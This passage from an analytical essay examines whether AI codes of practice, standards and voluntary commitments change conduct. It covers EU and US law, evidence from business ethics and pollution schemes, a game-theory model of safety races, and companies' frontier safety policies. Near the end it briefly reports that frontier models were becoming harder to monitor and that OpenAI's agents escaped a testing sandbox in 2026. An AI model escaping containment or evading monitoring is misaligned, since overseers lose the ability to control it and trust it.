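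Signatories get a recognised way to demonstrate compliance and a more predictable regulator. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, and that other companies may receive more requests for information. It must also take commitments under the code into account when setting fines, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

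| Instrument | Who writes it | Effect of following it | If a company does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity once cited | It must show that it meets the Act |
| Common specification | The Commission, with a vote by member states | Presumption of conformity | It must justify its solution as at least equivalent |
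| Code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and others taking part | Recognised evidence of compliance, but no presumption | It must show other adequate means of compliance |

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* also identifies a problem with combining voluntary promises and legal penalties. Some of a code's commitments may exceed what the law requires. If the regulator enforces these as strictly as the legal minimum, companies will stop making them, and a company that never signed may face less scrutiny than one that signed and fell short. The article suggests protecting companies that try in good faith to keep their extra promises. This would encourage companies to sign, but promises would again go unenforced, at least where they go beyond the law.

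The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Act obliges both companies to answer a regulator, which their signatures on the code alone would not have done.

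It is harder to establish whether the answers are complete. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society, two other campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories noted that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about test results and computing power. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to evaluate models, fine companies and remove products from the market, as well as request information. The law has given the code a regulator with real powers, but so far the Commission has mostly used the mildest ones.

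### American routes

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its states have instead used codes and standards in two main ways: as a defence for companies that follow them, and as published commitments that companies must keep.

Legal defences for companies that follow a standard usually refer to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, issued in January 2023. The framework divides the management of AI risks into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It is voluntary, but a Texas statute in force since January 2026 gives companies a reason to use it. The statute forbids, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that finds a violation through its own internal review can escape liability if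 it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation.

The Texas defence is a weaker use of a standard than it looks. Most of the state's prohibitions depend on intent, so a company is unlikely to first learn of a violation, such as deliberate discrimination, through an internal review. NIST's framework also sets no threshold for compliance, so a court would have to decide what substantial compliance means. And because the defence refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, a federal agency can change what counts as a defence in Texas without a vote in the state's legislature. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. In the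 EU, by contrast, a revised standard has no legal effect until the Commission has assessed and cited it.

Colorado's legislature went further in 2024. As passed, its AI act required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A business that used AI for these decisions had to run a risk management programme, and the act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging it. A company that found and cured a violation had a defence if it otherwise followed one of these frameworks. The act came closer to the European model because it combined this defence with a substantive duty. It met heavy opposition, and in 2025 the legislature delayed its start from February to the end of June 2026 to allow time to reconsider it.

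California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes large AI developers' own codes legally binding. It applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each of them must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it takes national and international standards into account. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act also forbids false or misleading statements about compliance, protects certain employees who report dangers, and allows the attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

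The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed something similar in 1982 under the name "enforced self-regulation". In his scheme, each company would write rules suited to its own business, a public agency would approve them, and breaking them would then be an offence. SB 53 also makes it risky for a company to break its own commitments, but no one has to approve them as strict enough before the company relies on them. A company must cover the required topics, but it can fairly easily set modest limits, and it may loosen them later if it explains why in public.

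The size of the penalty also matters. For a company with worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the maximum European fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

Consumer law still applies where no special AI law does. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this, and the resulting order forbids it to make such claims without competent testing. In 2025, after the change of administration, the agency took similar action against Workado, whose tool for detecting AI-written text was advertised as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said the tool was only 53 per cent accurate in tests on general content.

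Both companies had made claims that an investigator could check. A company that only calls itself "committed to fairness" runs much less risk, so the law against deception can encourage lawyers to write vaguer codes. For a first deception of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order governing future conduct, and the company faces civil penalties only if it violates that order. SB 53 partly closes the gap for the largest developers by requiring their frameworks to address specific subjects, so they cannot avoid liability by saying nothing.

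State laws also face a political threat. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a company deciding how much to invest in compliance may reasonably wonder whether the statute will survive.

### When the law waits for standards

If a statute leaves the detail to standards, the people who write them can delay its application. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A few weeks before the first date, with no harmonised standard yet cited, the EU postponed both dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

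In the amending regulation, the European Union gave the late standards as one reason. It also cited member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities, and said these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. A company unsure whether the rules covered its product could not reasonably have blamed JTC 21 alone.

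The timetable was unrealistic from the start. The Commission originally allowed less than two years, well short of what an ISO standard usually takes. Experts had little earlier work to build on, and legislators were still changing the text of the law. According to Longterm Wiki, the first draft, EN 18286, reached public enquiry two months after the extended deadline of August 2025. A more realistic timetable would have avoided some of the embarrassment, but it would not have produced the standards any sooner.

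There was a reasonable case for delaying the law somewhat to wait for harmonised standards, because its duties were so open-ended. Companies could in principle have met the essential requirements directly, since the standards are voluntary. EU data protection law has worked in roughly this way since 2018, with broad duties that regulators and courts interpret as cases arise. Large companies can afford the lawyers this takes. But a firm of twenty people that sells one hiring tool would have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" data meant, and inspectors would have had no more guidance than the firm did.

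The case for tying codes and standards to law is much weaker for prohibitions. The EU AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025 with no harmonised standards to explain them. The regulation that postponed the Act's high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and companies have had to obey that ban since 2 December 2026. It requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from some providers, a requirement too general to be a technical specification. Legislators could evidently legislate without a standard when the harm was plain and they wanted to act quickly.

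The EU also had a substitute that it did not use. Article 41 allows common specifications for failures such as the two missed deadlines, but the EU listed those specifications, too, among the things that were not ready. Perhaps officials who were late with their own guidelines could not have written specifications any faster. If so, the fallback was weaker than the law made it appear, and a legislature that relies on one ought to pay for staff to prepare it while the committee is still working.

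The amendment did avoid a worse form of dependence on standards. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with final dates in case that never happened. This would have given companies whose employees sit on the drafting committee an interest in slow progress on the standards, even if none acted on it. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. If the remaining standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless the EU changes the law a second time.

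The amendment also requires the Commission to request additional documents from the standards bodies to help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and older product laws together. This is sensible for medical device makers, who would otherwise face two sets of paperwork, but it adds work for a committee that is already behind.

The postponement will also have effects after the new deadlines pass. A high-risk system already on the market before its deadline is generally exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, and the European Union has clarified that the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. The Act sets a separate, later deadline for systems meant for public authorities. But a private employer could buy a CV-screening tool in 2028 that first went on sale in November 2027. Unless the tool's design had changed significantly, its provider would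 not have to meet the requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight.

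## Evidence on whether codes change conduct

Until a law applies, a code or standard has to change conduct without legal force. Researchers have used experiments on individuals, surveys of companies and comparisons of thousands of factories to test whether codes do so. Most of this research concerns matters outside AI, such as kickbacks and air pollution.

### The ACM code experiment

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran the experiment that Hagendorff later cited against AI guidelines. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers, most of them over 40, to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the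 ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read the same 11 short written cases, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The researchers took most of the cases from questions programmers had posted on an online forum. They preferred cases that had divided a small pilot group, because people can answer easy questions without a code.

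Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 cases, for students or professionals. One case resembled Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write software that evaded a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. A news story may have had more influence than the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 did. But the researchers did not choose at random which students knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

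The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the code shifted answers to a case by roughly 27 percentage points or more. In the case about collecting users' data, professionals who saw the code were 13 points more likely to choose one of the two actions, and students showed a 16-point difference in the same direction. Some gaps of this size are likely by chance among 11 cases, but a larger study might find that this one was real. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what a code adds to such a general statement.

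Vignettes measure what people say they would do, as McNamara and colleagues acknowledge. Refusing to write the cheating software carries no risk in a questionnaire, but at work it might lose a developer a promotion, so both groups probably gave more ethical answers than their conduct would match. Vignettes can also miss some of what a code does. In Davis's account, an engineer uses her profession's code to resist her boss, and counts on colleagues to do the same. Participants in the experiment had no boss or colleagues, so the code could work only by changing their minds about what was right. The result is therefore fair evidence against reading a code greatly improving a developer's judgement, but poor evidence about whether a code helps a developer who already knows what is right.

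### Company codes

Research on business ethics covers more people and more kinds of evidence, but its results conflict. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies of company codes. About 35 per cent found that codes were effective, 16 per cent found a weak positive relationship, 33 per cent found no significant relationship and 14 per cent had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm. These figures give a classroom exercise the same weight as a survey of hundreds of companies, so they don't show how large a typical code's effect is.

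Kaptein and Schwartz attribute the conflicting findings largely to differences in what researchers studied. Some researchers counted a statement of values as a code, while others meant a list of specific rules, and they measured different outcomes, such as reduced fraud or improved reputation. Few checked what the codes contained. One study tested whether codes improved diversity without checking whether the codes mentioned it.

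The choice of method also affected the results. About 61 per cent of the studies asked people for their impressions, which tended to be favourable. In a 1980 survey, for example, 91 per cent of managers said they were satisfied with their company's code, but they could have been satisfied with a code that had no effect. Experiments on students had less favourable results, perhaps because they usually tested decisions made immediately after reading a code, before following it could become a habit.

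Only four studies used more or less objective records of conduct. One compared 485 American manufacturers and found that codes had a slight but insignificant effect on how often federal agencies took civil action against the companies. However, a company may write a code because it is already in trouble with regulators, which would make codes look less effective than they are. Another study followed Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, where damage to company vehicles fell by 25 per cent within six months of a new code. Kaptein, one of the study's researchers, had helped more than 40 companies develop codes. A before-and-after comparison at one airport cannot separate the effect of the code from the effects of other changes, and six months is too short to show whether the improvement lasted.

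The studies are more informative about what support a code needs to change conduct. In a 1979 experiment, 165 business students had to decide whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Those whose letter from the company's president supported ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter did not mention it. A 1987 experiment suggested that codes had an effect only when they came with sanctions.

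In a 1982 study, participants imagined that their boss had made a serious error in a report and wanted them to sign it and destroy the correct figures. Telling them that the company's code protected anyone who reported such errors changed their decisions by only 3 per cent. The researchers concluded that codes were not very effective. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the study showed only that a manager has more influence than a code. That is a fair criticism of the method, but the result still suggests that a code would be little help to an engineer who, like Lund, is under pressure from a manager.

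*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) tested the existence of a code, its content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers supported it. Together, these factors accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in observed unethical behaviour. The existence of a code alone explained very little, and under some conditions a code was counterproductive. Similarly, in an earlier American survey, employees had a worse impression of conduct at work where a code had no other support, and a better one where the company also provided ethics training and an ethics office.

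These are correlations, and a well-run company may have both supportive managers and honest staff for other reasons. *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, a thesis on business codes, rates many of the primary studies as poor quality.

### Responsible Care

Pollution is easier to measure than honesty, so voluntary schemes for factories provide better evidence of what companies do. The American chemical industry's trade association launched one, Responsible Care, in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the public tended to blame the whole industry for such accidents. The association required all its members to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their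 own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for poor performance.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms, of which 130 to 160 were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each factory's expected emissions from its number of employees and line of business, and subtracted that estimate from its actual emissions. A positive score meant that a factory polluted more than similar factories, and a firm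 improved if its average score fell.

Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership made poor performers look like everyone else, which reduced the pressure on them to improve.

The slower improvement was not a robust result, however. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant. This method depends on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The safest conclusion is that the scheme did not noticeably speed up its members' progress. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry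 fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have announced large reductions that had nothing to do with Responsible Care.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, re-examined Responsible Care using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, to separate the effect of membership from the characteristics of the firms that chose it. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so the company joins, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing else has changed there. The researchers used such cases to estimate how membership itself affected a plant.

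The researchers found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 per cent higher than that of comparable non-members, a difference about equal to the average plant's reduction in one year. The method assumes that a company like Dow does not use what it learns at a plant in New Jersey to reduce pollution at one in Louisiana. The researchers also had to use the number of employees as a proxy for a plant's output.

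The data end just before the association began to require outside certification, so they cannot show whether certification helped. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that industry was already responding to such criticism by pointing to a new management system and outside verification of security measures.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, published in 1996, is a management-system standard for a plant's effects on the environment. It requires the plant to review these effects, adopt a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems, but it sets no limit on pollution. A plant may declare that it conforms or pay an outside auditor to certify that it does.

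In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared 3,709 American plants subject to clean air law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. Using data on violations in 2000 and 2001, they estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent in violation of that law by about 25 days a year. A companion study of more than 3,000 plants, *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified plants also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

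Most of the 25-day difference comes from statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, certified plants were in violation 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year. Adjustment was necessary because plants with middling compliance records were the most likely to seek certification. The main version of the analysis assumes that a plant's earlier emissions affect its later compliance only by changing how likely it is to seek certification, which cannot be fully tested. Potoski and Prakash report that their result does not depend on this assumption.

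In *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*, a review prepared for a project on soft law for AI, Coglianese considers Potoski and Prakash's work perhaps the best on environmental management systems, but finds the effects underwhelming. In a 2006 book, Potoski and Prakash put the gain in compliance at only one week a year. Coglianese calculates that the effect on toxic emissions would move a typical plant up by at most three places in a ranking of 100. Even this improvement might partly reflect better paperwork, since plants report their own emissions and management systems are good at improving records.

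### Whether outside audit explains the difference

Potoski and Prakash suggest that ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care because outside auditors checked certified plants. The regulators and plant managers they interviewed often said that the audits discouraged companies from neglecting their commitments. But the two schemes also differed in other ways.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | ISO 14001 certification around 2000 |
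|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Every member of the trade association, with many large and relatively dirty firms | Individual plants that applied, often with middling compliance records |
| Who checked | The company itself | An outside auditor, every year |
| Worst penalty | Expulsion, never used for poor performance | Loss of the certificate, rarely a realistic threat |
| Main measure | Toxic emissions | Time in violation of clean air law, and toxic emissions |
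| Result | No faster improvement than non-members | Slightly better than plants without a certificate |

The audits were also fairly weak. Coglianese notes that a company could keep its certificate by correcting the faults the auditor found, and that the results stayed private. An audit could cost $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant, so the managers who paid for one may already have been unusually committed. If so, the audit would identify better plants without improving them, which would help a customer choosing a supplier but not a government hoping that certification will reduce pollution.

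A cleaner test would compare certified plants with plants that run the same kind of environmental management system without an outside auditor. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) reports that the vast majority of plants with such a system, or parts of one, do not have it certified, so there are many uncertified plants to use in the comparison.

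The American nuclear industry is a better example of effective outside checks. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. However, it had few members, and regulation limited competition among them, whereas AI companies have no such protection.

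### What AI developers need to use a principle

Developers may also ignore a principle because they don't know how to apply it. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) studied 100 documents and websites and identified 121 attempts to put AI principles into practice. These included 28 pieces of software and 26 sets of guidelines, but only ten training courses and six checklists. Tidjon and Khomh concluded that developers lacked effective tools and practical training. The study covered what organisations had published, so it could not show which tools anyone used.

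Interviews give a better idea of daily work. In a 2019 study, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and surveyed 267. Academic researchers had concentrated on methods for correcting unfair models, but practitioners often wanted help collecting better data. A technically sound tool can therefore fail to address the problem a team has.

Authority and time matter too. In 2020 Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners, whose companies often left fairness work to individuals who happened to care about it. A checklist could give these people an official reason to raise a problem, but a team under pressure to release a product could also tick the boxes without much thought. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues, who published interviews with 26 practitioners in 2021, found that companies often acted on ethical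 problems only after outside pressure, such as bad press. Staff often worked on these problems in addition to the job their managers assessed them on.

People who agree to such interviews probably care more about ethics than most of their colleagues, and they are describing their own work. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released. Many teams now build on a model that another company trained, so they may not be able to improve the training data even if they want to.

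Still, these accounts agree with the research on company codes and make its findings more concrete. If a company's code requires its hiring software to be fair, the developers need data to compare error rates for different groups, and time in the schedule to do it. Somebody also needs the authority to delay the release if the results are bad, and that person's bonus should not depend on releasing on time. Without these, developers could be unable to follow the code even if they agreed with it.

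### When a code works

The strongest evidence is that a code needs the support of managers. Experiments and surveys with different weaknesses both support this finding, and interviews with AI practitioners describe what it is like to work without that support. Sanctions probably help, though the experimental evidence for them comes from students, and the nuclear industry had advantages besides sanctions. Outside audits may also help, but this is less certain because nobody has fully separated their effect from that of the kind of company that agrees to them.

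Low participation limits what even an effective scheme can achieve. Coglianese estimates that at most 2 per cent of American facilities with enough environmental impact to need a federal air or water permit have an ISO 14001 certificate. If the worst polluters don't adopt a standard, it can improve every plant that does and still barely reduce air pollution.

Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect of ISO 14001, a voluntary standard, on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. Their earlier study measured the standard's success by compliance with clean air law. ISO/IEC 42001 applies much the same approach to AI. If it works as ISO 14001 did, it may help companies comply with rules set by others, but few such rules exist yet for many uses of AI.

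## Evidence on whether AI companies keep their own codes

The plants risked little by adopting ISO 14001, since the standard set no limit on pollution. A frontier safety policy can be much riskier for a company, which may have to hold back a model while its rivals release theirs. A simple game shows why this is a problem even when every company wants the code to work.

Suppose two AI companies have promised to test each new model for three months before release. If both keep the promise, each earns 3. If both break it, accidents put customers off and each earns 2. If only one breaks it, that company reaches the market first and earns 4, while the other earns 1.

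| Earnings (A, B) | B keeps the code | B breaks the code |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the code | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks the code | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B keeps the code, company A earns 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the code, A earns 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore earns 1 more by breaking the code, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both break the code and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept it.

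A penalty reverses the result if its expected cost, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, is more than 1. The chance of detection has to be above 20 per cent for a fine of 5 and above 50 per cent for a fine of 2. A fine of less than 1 would not deter either company even if detection were certain.

### Races and penalties

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues have studied more realistic versions of this game, in which companies race through many rounds of development. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two companies share a market in proportion to how fast they work, and each can save time and money by skipping safety precautions. Suppose the market is worth 12 per round, precautions cost 1, and a company that skips them works twice as fast. Two careful companies earn 5 each, and two careless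 ones earn 6 each. If only one is careless, it earns 8 and the other earns 3.

With these numbers alone, both companies would do best to be careless. But the model also includes a risk that a disaster wipes out a careless company's earnings. In a single round, two careless companies still do better than two careful ones if the risk is below about 17 per cent. If the risk is between about 17 and 37 per cent, both would do better if both were careful, but each still gains by being careless whatever the other does. A code could help most in this range.

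Punishing all carelessness would deter it in the middle range, but it would also slow companies whose shortcuts do little harm. Han and colleagues found that blanket penalties can make everyone worse off. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), they instead let companies agree to act safely and punished only those that broke the agreement. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that this greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the dangerous range without over-regulating the rest. The result supports Davis's view of a code as an agreement, provided someone detects and punishes violations.

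In the example, only the companies lose money in a disaster. If the disaster also harmed other people, precautions would be worth taking at risks well below 17 per cent, and a company that had never signed the agreement could still do serious damage.

The simple game leaves out some reasons to keep a code. One is that companies usually deal with each other more than once. If A breaks the code and B responds by never keeping it again, A gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. A then does better by keeping the code if the chance of another round is always more than 50%. But B can retaliate only if it notices the violation, and A may not fear retaliation if it expects to win the whole market.

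Staff and customers may also reward a company for keeping its code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If a good reputation is worth more than 1 to a company, it has the same effect as the fine. However, Amodei is describing his own company's recruitment, and he accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

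### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

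Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76 per cent of the scores. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

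The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Results varied widely between indicators:

| Indicator | Companies with sufficient public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
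| Test for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or helped to sell the product. All of them reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway, and all of them met the indicator on joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. The commitment with the highest overall score, 92 per cent, was to help people identify AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies made no models of that kind, so they could pass without doing anything, but the other half averaged 84 per cent.

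Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none scored more than two-thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results, but only the lower figure is possible given those scores.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company could have kept a promise without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. The scores could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study did not compare the companies' conduct before and after they signed, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything.

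The study shows that the public could not tell whether companies had kept many of their promises. The White House had no system for monitoring the promises and no penalty for breaking them. In terms of the simple game, both the fine and the chance of detection were close to zero, so any pressure to keep the promises had to come from elsewhere.

### The Seoul commitments and frontier safety policies

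The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what it would do if a model reached them. The strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

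The latest full count comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found in December 2025 that 12 of the 20 companies had published a frontier safety policy. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published nothing comparable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

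Some of the companies that did publish a policy left out things they had promised in Seoul. Only nine of the 12 policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine contained conditions for halting the deployment of a model and eight for halting its development, while Cohere's contained neither.

The wording also varied. Meta's policy said the company "will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. xAI's policy described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could choose not to use them without breaking the policy.

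Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. But they also found the companies' commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that few outsiders have checked whether companies comply and that no standard audit exists.

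Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their policies, based on the companies' answers to a survey. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and xAI a failing one. The index covers much more than whether a company follows its policy, so the failing grade does not prove that xAI's survey answer was false. Even so, a company's survey answer is not a substitute for an inspection.

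### Promises that companies withdrew

It is easier to tell when a company withdraws a promise. Google made its pledge on weapons in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Its list of forbidden applications also covered surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 the company removed the whole list.

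Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the company's reasons in a blog post, citing global competition for AI leadership and an increasingly complex geopolitical situation. They argued that democracies should lead, and wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that would support national security, among other aims. In the new principles, the company promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

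People can reasonably believe that helping a democracy defend itself is right, and Google may have come to think its old pledge was mistaken. But the change also opened a valuable market, and the new text is harder to test because Google itself judges whether its oversight of a weapon is adequate, while outsiders could often tell whether it was building one. OpenAI had also removed a ban on military uses from its usage policy a year earlier, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 described a shift towards military AI across the industry.

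Anthropic withdrew a central promise of its safety policy. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The third version, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what the company thought the whole industry should do.

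Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. It argued that if careful companies stopped and others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy would be very hard to achieve without collective action or government help.

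This argument goes further than the simple game, in which a company that keeps the code when others don't loses only money. Anthropic claimed that the public would lose too. That could be true if a pause by one company just moved customers and staff to more reckless rivals. But any company that considers itself more careful than its competitors can say the same, and most probably do. In Davis's terms, a code cannot protect anyone if every member may set it aside whenever others might not follow it. Similarly, OpenAI's policy already lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

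### The pauses of 2026

Companies also held back in 2026 when doing so put them at a disadvantage. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own safety policy. At that level, the policy requires safeguards even during development. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

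The new precautions did not work for long. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that the company's agents had again got out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

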